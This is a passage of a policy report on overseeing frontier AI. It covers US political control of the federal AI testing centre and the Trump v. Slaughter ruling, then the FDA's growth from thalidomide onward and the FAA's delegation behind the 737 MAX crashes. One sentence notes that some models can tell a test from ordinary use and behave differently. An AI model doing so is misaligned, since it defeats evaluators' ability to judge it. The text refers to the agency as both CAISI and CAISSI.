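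In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios rather than to the Commerce Department, which suggests he thought the two officials were responsible. His letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026) argued that published findings help outside researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

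Security concerns explain some of the administration's secrecy, but not a general halt to publication. The executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and a detailed report on what a model can break into would help criminals. But the government can leave attack methods out of a report, and it has good reason to publicise weaknesses in Chinese models.

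Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July while Washington was rethinking how to oversee frontier models, as Stanciuc noted. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. Companies rarely lobby for bigger budgets for the people who test their products. But a developer with sound models gains from a tester that the public believes, so OpenAI's lobbying is not evidence of capture.

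In October President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the White House's lead official on AI. Clayton's task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A week later, plans emerged to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

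Critics quoted in that story fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result, but the reports are unpublished, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Technical judgement had no secure place in the decision behind the export-control order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded, including Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. None worked at CAISSI. Fall, then CAISSI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

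Later, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while a deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for other demands. But the central question was whether Amazon's workaround gave attackers anything they couldn't get from weaker models on the market. That was a technical question, and CAISSI, which had apparently tested the model, was well placed to answer it. The government didn't publish an answer, though Anthropic published its own.

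A public finding from CAISSI would have helped whichever side was right. If it had confirmed a serious danger, the government would have had evidence for an order that looked to many people like revenge. A finding of little new would have given officials a respectable reason to back down sooner, however a court might have ruled on the order.

The episode also shows that political control and capture are different problems that can overlap. A company's complaint set off the order, and Transformer lists business leaders among those with influence over the outcome. But proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require evidence that those companies meant to turn policy to their advantage and that this harmed the public, and nobody outside the government has the records to show either.

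### The case for being close to the White House

The Associated Press story includes the opposing view that moving CAISSI's officials closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. Events in June support that argument, since CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on the order.

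UK AISI now answers to the Prime Minister's department, and Britain offers a better precedent than critics of that move may allow. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The institute has since been promised £120 million, and its closeness to the Prime Minister gave its staff an audience for the unwelcome warning that current safety techniques may prove inadequate.

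There is also a democratic argument for political control. Deciding whether to keep a risky but useful product off the market means choosing whose interests count, and voters can remove a president but not a laboratory director. This argument applies to the decision but not to the technical findings behind it. An elected leader is entitled to allow the release of a model whose safeguards fail 1% of the time, but has no special authority to determine whether the rate is 1%.

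The important difference between the two countries is that UK AISI can still publish. If CAISI's staff could publish too, working in the White House would probably be an advantage. If they can only advise in private, nobody else will know whether the president followed the evidence. Moving three senior people out of such a small centre may also weaken the testing that makes their advice valuable. As of November, the hoped-for money had not arrived.

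### What protection from dismissal offered

For most of the past century, Congress protected some regulators by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a good reason, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The aim was to stop the threat of dismissal from influencing their decisions, since an official who can lose a job over a finding has a reason to soften it. *A President Unbound* quotes the Supreme Court's phrase for this threat, the "coercive influence" of the removal power.

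The Supreme Court removed most of this protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law and has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but said their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court's 1935 decision protecting an FTC commissioner in the same position.

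The Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so its commissioners exercise executive power. Roberts also doubted that protected agencies are independent, since officials free of the president's control often become more subservient to Congress. That concern is reasonable for AI, because AI companies lobby Congress heavily. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice.

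Members of the Federal Reserve's board are still protected from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, because of the central bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the *Cook* ruling as narrow because it rested on the government's failure to let the governor argue her case. An AI agency founded in the 2020s could hardly claim a similar history.

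CAISI's directors never had protection from dismissal, so the ruling did not change their position. But if Congress now created an AI regulator that could license models, fine developers or order a model off the market, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters both suggested Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if the agencies had not been independent of the president. Legislators who distrust a president therefore have a reason not to create a strong AI regulator.

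A body that only tests models might be in a better position. The Supreme Court left standing the idea that an agency without executive power may be exempt from the rule, and it did not define the limits of that power. A laboratory that tests models with the developers' consent, publishes the results and orders nobody to do anything could plausibly claim to be such an agency. That claim is untested. It would be weaker for a unit inside the Commerce Department, and weaker still if CAISI also licensed and supervised private auditors, as a draft House bill proposes. Congress may therefore have to put testing and enforcement in separate bodies, or choose between giving the testers power and protecting them.

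The evaluators may need protection more than their director does, because they write the findings. Separate rules protect ordinary civil servants from arbitrary dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may affect those rules too.

### Fixed terms, a duty to publish and a mandate in law

A fixed term for CAISI's director would now offer only limited protection from dismissal in the United States. The FTC's commissioners had seven-year terms, and the president dismissed two of them anyway. A five-year term, for example, could still create an expectation that a director outlasts one administration, and the president would have to break it openly. Requiring Senate confirmation would give the Senate some influence over the choice of director, but it would also lengthen the vacancies CAISI already has.

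Congress could do more through procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies' work, and suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a decision or some support from the minority party. These requirements suit a commission that writes rules over several years, but they work poorly for a frontier release because a minority-party member could block an urgent order for weeks while the model was already in use.

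A duty to publish looks like the most useful reform. The government already publishes its car crash test results, and Congress could similarly require CAISI to release a summary of each evaluation within a set time, leaving out attack methods and genuine trade secrets, and to explain any longer delay to the relevant committees. A president could still dismiss the director, but officials who wanted to withhold a report would have to break the law or explain the delay to Congress. The rule would also protect evaluators from pressure by a future employer, since a softened finding would be open to criticism from rival laboratories.

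The main objection to a strict duty to publish test results is that developers submit their models voluntarily and might stop if every weakness became public. A company preparing to list on the stock market would prefer a private warning. UK AISI's record suggests that most developers will tolerate publication, particularly if they have time to fix a flaw first, but the institute has some freedom to choose what it releases. A strict duty would work better alongside a legal right of access to models, because a company could not then avoid a bad report by declining the test.

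Writing CAISSI's responsibilities into law would make it harder for a new administration to drop them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would do this, also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether to give it more authority. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that the bill would let CAISSI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has national security laboratories, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth may conflict with a finding that would delay a profitable product.

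A legal mandate would let Congress ask why the centre had not done a job that the law required, which is a stronger question than it could ask in August. The mandate would not have stopped the White House from removing Burns, and it would not force a president to listen. Britain faces fewer constitutional obstacles. No statute protects UK AISI, so a prime minister could stop its publications as easily as Washington stopped CAISI's, but Parliament could give its director a protected term whenever it chose. It already does this for the head of the National Audit Office, who serves for ten years and can be removed only by a vote of both Houses.

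## How did the early FDA build its expertise?

People who want governments to license frontier AI often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a new medicine off the American market until its maker proves that it is safe and effective. The agency began as a chemistry bureau without that power, and it took about sixty years to gain both the power and enough staff to use it well.

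### Chemists without a veto

Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, announced a Drug Laboratory in 1902, according to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. Its first director, Lyman Kebler, came from the drug company Smith Kline and French and at first worked alone. Wiley also lobbied for years for the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines from interstate trade. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary*, a speech about the 1938 law that replaced the Act, describes Wiley's vision, in which chemists would find violations by testing products and explain them to the makers, who would then correct them.

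In 1909 and 1910, chemists at one of the bureau's laboratories examined about 1,900 samples and recommended prosecution over 115 of them. But companies did not have to send the bureau anything before selling a medicine, and the government had to prove in court that a label was false. After the bureau seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress extended the law to such claims in 1912 but required the government to prove an intent to defraud.

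*Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) gives an example of how hard that was. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the court the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for Barlett.

By the mid-1930s the FDA knew that diet products containing dinitrophenol were killing people. No law required medicines to be safe, so the agency could only issue warnings, and hiring more chemists would not have changed that.

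In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for streptococcal infections, that contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested for toxicity until patients had died. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock. A bill to replace the 1906 Act had stalled in Congress since 1933, and a revised version passed in June 1938.

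### Reading the company's evidence

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to test a new drug and send the FDA results showing it was safe before selling it. This requirement is the main reason a fairly small agency can oversee a large industry. The FDA needs reviewers who can recognize a badly designed study, a claim that goes beyond the data or a missing test, but it does not need a laboratory for every drug. It can hold a drug back until the company fixes the problem.

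The 1938 law gave reviewers little time. A company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within sixty days. More than 1,200 applications arrived in the first year, about 23 a week. In 1955 a committee of consumers and industry leaders, chaired by an executive of the food company General Mills, recommended at least tripling the agency's staff.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who joined the FDA in August 1960, recalled in an agency oral history that only twelve or thirteen medical officers were then reviewing new drugs. Several worked half-time while they built up a private practice. The pay was low, and many left for drug companies. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Kelsey also thought many of the reviewers sympathised with the industry.

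### Thalidomide

Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe, because they thought it would be easy for a newcomer. The applicant, the American company William S. Merrell, expected approval in time for Christmas, its best season for selling sedatives.

All three people who reviewed the file found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and noticed that Merrell had mistranslated some of the original studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, which mattered because animals that absorb little of a harmful drug can survive large doses of it. Kelsey found that most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. An incomplete application could not go ahead, so the reviewers listed the gaps and sent it back, and did so again when Merrell's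 additions fell short.

Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative had seen the letter too but had not mentioned it. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Her earlier research on quinine and embryos had made her alert to this risk. She asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, but Merrell had only a study of its use in the last weeks. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug, which had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe.

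Kelsey's team did no experiments. They needed relevant training, a subscription to a foreign journal and the legal power to say that Merrell's application was not good enough. But they could judge only what was in the application. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, while the list it first sent the FDA named 30 or 40. The agency later linked ten cases of malformed limbs to these supplies, and at least seven more to pills obtained abroad.

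Cato Institute (2024) disputes the usual account of this success. It argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, and quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have stopped it. Kelsey's account partly supports the first claim, since Merrell had agreed to print warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage, and the two sides were still arguing over the label when news of the birth defects came from Germany. Although the reviewers did not predict the defects, they held up a poorly supported application for fourteen months, long enough for the evidence to emerge elsewhere.

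### Proof that a drug works

Thalidomide revived a reform bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing since 1961, and Congress passed it in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled studies". A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, to avoid mistaking natural recovery for a cure. The law also ended automatic approval. It dealt with the problem of the 1,000 doctors by requiring companies to show the FDA their plans for human trials before starting them.

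A company that sent in weak evidence now risked losing sales until it produced better evidence. Merrell had missed one Christmas season and was about to miss a second when thalidomide collapsed, and other companies could see what the delay had cost. Kelsey, who later ran the branch that reviewed proposed trials, recalled being shocked by how poor the studies were when she arrived. She thought they had improved greatly since, partly because of the 1962 law and partly because the science of drug testing had advanced. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, but by the time Kelsey gave this account, applications commonly ran to 150 or more.

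The new power also seems to have drawn scientists to the agency, since an FDA reviewer could now influence how every company in the country tested its drugs. The FDA formed its first advisory committee, under Walter Modell of Cornell University, to help put the law into practice. In July 1966 Commissioner James Goddard swore in 65 physicians on one day, about five times as many as had been reviewing new drugs when Kelsey arrived. The FDA had found physicians very hard to hire in 1960, though no one has shown that influence attracted the new ones more than money or circumstance did.

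### Borrowing 180 experts

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. There were more than 3,000 of them, with over 16,000 claims about what they could treat, and the agency could not review them while also handling new applications. In 1966 it contracted with the National Academy of Sciences to do the first assessment. According to the FDA, 30 panels of six experts rated the drugs, which works out to about 90 claims per expert. The panels read evidence that the companies submitted, much as Kelsey had, and ran no trials.

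The Academy's experts finished their reports in three years. The FDA then had to re-examine the reports, publish its findings and act on them, which took until 1981 for 90% of the drugs. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. The FDA could get expert judgement quickly from outside, but it needed its own staff to turn that judgement into decisions that took products off the market.

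The arrangement outlasted the review, and *Fifty Years of Expert Advice* (Schwartz, 2016) traces the FDA's routine use of outside panels to it. Outside experts can have their own interests, however. The historian Dominique Tobbell found that during the 1960s the drug industry, hoping to avoid tighter control, worked with academic physicians to set up an expert body to advise the government on drug policy.

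### How long it took and what it cost

| Year | People | Money, not adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | One man in the Drug Laboratory | |
| 1960 to 1962 | 12 or 13 medical officers reviewing new drugs | $40 million for the whole agency in 1962 |
| 1970 | | $90 million |
| 1980 | 8,182 staff, of whom 2,102 worked on human drugs | $340 million |
| 2008 | 9,818 staff, 2,996 on human drugs | $2.2 billion |
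| 2024 | 19,744 staff, 7,542 on human drugs | $6.9 billion |

The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration* (2008) quotes the historian Philip Hilts, who wrote that Congress gave the agency new duties in 1962 without the money to carry them out. This seems a little too strong, because spending rose from $40 million in 1962 to $70 million in 1964, according to figures compiled by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns on government spending. But spending then barely changed until 1967, just as the review of older drugs was starting.

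The FDA gained the power to review drugs before sale in 1938, 32 years after its first mandate. It took more than twenty years after that to show, with thalidomide, that its reviewers could find serious faults in a company's file, and they did so with a tiny staff and some luck. The agency became dependably competent, with enough physicians, a legal standard of evidence and a system of outside advice, no earlier than the late 1960s, about thirty years after the 1938 Act. Much of the delay was political, so a government that started with proper funding and the powers the FDA gained in 1962 could probably move faster.

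### Reputation and the drugs that never came

Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's influence goes well beyond its formal powers. Doctors, scientists, Congress and the public came to believe that the agency was competent and protective, and its handling of thalidomide did much to convince them. Because of that reputation, companies designed their trials to suit the FDA before it asked, politicians hesitated to overrule it, and its ideas about good evidence spread through medicine. On this account, an agency gains power by making good decisions that people can see. The US government's centre for testing frontier models can hardly do that while the administration keeps the centre's assessments private.

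The economist Sam Peltzman was much more critical in 1973. He argued that the 1962 law harmed patients more by reducing the number of new drugs than it helped them by protecting them from useless ones. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public can see the victims of a bad drug they approve, while patients who die because a good drug was delayed usually never know it could have saved them.

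Defenders of the law reply that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Based on the review of older products, a rough estimate is that a third of the 26 missing drugs a year were useless, which still leaves about 17 useful ones missing. This estimate holds only if the law caused the whole decline, which is doubtful, since research costs were rising and the easier discoveries may have run out. Comparison with Britain suggests that the law, or the way the FDA applied it, caused at least part of the decline. Britain kept approving new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while the United States approved none, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation.

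The same account credits new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division with clearing much of the backlog. If so, some of the delay came from how the agency ran its reviews, and better management could reduce it without weakening standards. Carpenter's and Peltzman's views are therefore partly compatible. A strong reputation lets an agency demand better evidence and also protects it from blame when it takes too long.

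### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the FDA's decisions. Drug companies began to pay fees towards the review of their applications, and in return the FDA promised to meet targets for review times. Approval times then fell substantially. Meadows reports that the fees paid for a 60% increase in review staff, and that by 2002 the agency was meant to finish reviews of all new drugs within ten months.

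Some of the money for this came from the FDA's other programmes. By 2001 the FDA had about 1,000 more people reviewing drugs and biological products than in 1992, and about 1,000 fewer in its other programmes, such as food safety and medical devices. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress did not fund compulsory pay rises, while the fee law required the FDA to maintain its own spending on drug review. The FDA therefore made the cuts in its other programmes.

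Carpenter and two colleagues studied the deadlines in 2008. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. One of the 97 was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. CTV News reported that the FDA published its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter's team rechecked its numbers and stood by them.

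The percentages represent only about 14 drugs in one group and 7 in the other, so a few disputed cases could change the result. Carpenter said that nobody could point to a particular drug and show that two more months would have helped. Economists who adjusted for each drug's novelty found no link between review time and serious side effects. That does not quite settle the matter, because a fast review may be safe when reviewers finish early but risky when they hurry to meet a deadline. Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter's team as recommending more staff and less reliance on deadlines. An AI regulator with a 30-day limit would face the same pressure to hurry, with much less time.

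By 2024, fees supplied 48% of the FDA's budget, according to *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In 2023, fees paid for about two-thirds of the human drugs programme. The agency negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, which gives critics reason to worry about regulatory capture.

The FDA can also pay better than most agencies. Since 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act has allowed it to pay scientists who work on medical products up to $400,000 a year, the same as the president's salary. Even so, GAO found that the agency still had trouble recruiting and keeping staff, especially inspectors, who are not well paid and travel constantly. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, 18% of the 2024 workforce, and by that December it had not published the details. A new inspector of clinical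 research needs two to three years of training, so the agency can lose capacity much faster than it can rebuild it.

### Could the same method work for AI models?

*Certified Safe* proposes that companies should need explicit approval to release a frontier model, and notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have publicly supported this. The paper takes most of its proposed procedure from aircraft certification, but also uses the story of the elixir to argue that Congress should act before a disaster. In 2023 Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's methods in a similar paper about foundation models.

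The FDA's division of labour would suit AI well. The developer would pay for the tests and bear the burden of proof, and the regulator would look for faults in the evidence. The regulator would also have far fewer files to read than the FDA had in 1939, since only a few companies build frontier models.

The comparison is weaker on what counts as proof. Before a trial of a blood pressure drug, the company and the FDA can agree on an endpoint, the result the trial will measure. No one has agreed on an endpoint for showing that a model is safe. UK AISI's experiment on virus protocols resembles a controlled trial, but no regulator has said how much help a model may give novices and still win approval.

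A drug is also the same product after approval as it was in the trial, but a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards, and users may discover prompts that no tester tried. Unlike drugs, some models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently during it. Reviews as long as the FDA's could also fall behind new releases. The FDA aims to decide on most priority applications for novel drugs within eight months. An eight-month review that began when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 would run until February 2027, and Anthropic had released two newer models by the end of September 2026.

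Supporters of approval can use the FDA's history to answer the point about endpoints. In 1961 there was no standard test for harm to a fetus, but Kelsey could still ask Merrell for its evidence and refuse to proceed without it. Detailed standards came later, once companies had a reason to meet them. An AI regulator could likewise begin by rejecting applications with obvious gaps. It would have to expect some of the losses Peltzman described, because a reviewer without an agreed endpoint can always ask for one more test.

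The FDA's history doesn't show how to regulate products that keep changing. A company that alters an approved drug files a supplement, and the FDA reviews the change. An AI regulator would need staff who understood the models well enough to decide which of a developer's frequent changes were large enough to need a new review.

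## What happened when the FAA delegated certification to manufacturers?

The FDA leaves drug testing to the companies but has its own reviewers judge the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, goes further by letting manufacturers' employees make many of the official judgements, a practice called delegation. Flying became steadily safer for decades while this practice was in place. Then, in 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, partly because of software that few people at the FAA understood.

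### How certification works

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate for its factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds. For a type certificate, the company and the FAA first agree on which regulations apply. A new version of an old model does not have to meet all the latest ones, and the 737 MAX, certified in 2017, still followed some rules from 1967. The company then writes certification plans, which set out the analyses and tests for each system, and carries out that work. Finally, someone has to examine the evidence and find that the design complies.

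Delegation concerns this last step and is almost as old as federal regulation of flying. In 1927 the Commerce Department's Aeronautics Branch, a forerunner of the FAA, appointed private doctors to examine pilots. In the 1940s another forerunner began appointing manufacturers' engineers to approve technical data, because the government had too few specialists and the people who knew a design best worked for the company that made it.

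Most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate certification, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned the review after the 737 MAX crashes. A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, led the team of American experts and representatives of nine foreign authorities.

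### From appointed engineers to company units

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each engineer individually and gave them a contact at the agency. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a former Boeing engineer who recalled that "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if the engineers did not decide as the FAA would.

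In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which it had fully introduced by 2009. Under this program, the FAA authorises a company to do certification work on its behalf, and an experienced company such as Boeing chooses and manages the members of the unit that does the work. At Boeing, unit members' concerns generally went through company managers and advisers before reaching the FAA. The agency wanted this arrangement partly because its specialists were spending too much time on questions from individual engineers, but those questions were also one of the ways specialists learned about new designs.

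The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. A routine part and a flight-control system count equally in these percentages, so the percentages aren't alarming in themselves. It matters more whether the FAA kept the right tasks and had people who could do them.

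The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had between 42 and 45 staff, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 members. The office had 24 engineers, six of them senior, so each engineer had about 62 unit members to oversee. The engineers also had their own certification work, and the office had about two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA, when overseeing company units, often identified paperwork errors instead of serious hazards.

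### How the 737 MAX got its software

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a new Airbus by fitting larger, more efficient engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the new engines further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres their position tended to push the nose up, and the pilot's control column did not resist as smoothly as the rules required.

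Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's documents gave a typical reaction time of four seconds. They also mentioned the slow response repeatedly from 2015 to 2018, and several unit members knew about it, but none of them told the FAA because no rule required it.

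In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe the MCAS software outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. According to an email summarising their meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. A unit member, whose job was to represent the FAA, approved the plan.

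Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyers told Congress in 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA about it and described it as new. The House committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA such information. But the inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a change to the speed trim system that would rarely activate, so FAA engineers did not examine it closely.

On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. The new version could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. About three hours after the approval, the chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. House investigators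 could not establish whether the pilot knew about it, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation of the new version lasted about nine seconds. If a pilot stopped it after four seconds, the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. If a pilot was as slow as the one in the simulator, it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then activate again.

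Some of Boeing's engineers raised concerns about MCAS. In December 2015 a unit member asked by email whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who fought the software could end up with the plane badly out of trim. These concerns did not reach the FAA either. Boeing had also built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

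### What the FAA knew

The FAA staff who most needed to know that Boeing had made MCAS stronger were unaware of it. Courthouse News reported the inspector general's finding that flight-test staff knew about the change, but certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.

| FAA office | Its part in certifying the MAX | When it learned of the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle certification office | Its test pilots checked how the aircraft handled | During flight testing in 2016 |
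| Boeing oversight office | Supervised Boeing's unit and reviewed safety analyses | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decided what training pilots needed | After the first crash |

The FAA originally kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated final approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it sent the other back for corrections and delegated that approval too. It certified the aircraft on 8 March.

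Keeping the analyses might not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated certification plans and some other documents to reflect MCAS's larger role, and that descriptions of the software were scattered among several files. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) also reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes. An FAA engineer reading the official file would have struggled to learn how many sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

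The review's experts believed that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper, the formal document the agency uses to examine an unusual feature. They thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The 737 MAX programme produced 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about MCAS.

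### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off MCAS. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

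On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to respond to a runaway stabiliser, but it did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after every other national authority.

Between the crashes, FAA staff drafted a review of how the agency had certified MCAS. They found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the regulations. If they were right, the certification system could approve a dangerous aircraft without anyone breaking a technical rule.

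### Pressure on the people acting for the FAA

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two leaders of the MAX programme told House staff they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. The Department of Transportation inspector general's February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure its members were independent enough.

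The FAA's own staff also reported pressure. In a survey of its aviation safety employees, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

A dispute over Boeing's 787 is more concrete evidence. Boeing wanted to remove copper foil that protected the wings from lightning, and began building wings without it before the FAA had agreed. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change because of the risk that fuel would ignite. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers overruled their specialists. The agency's head of aviation safety said a manufacturer may build whatever it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it does not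 deliver an aircraft without approval. But a refusal is much more expensive once the wings are built, and the managers who decide know this.

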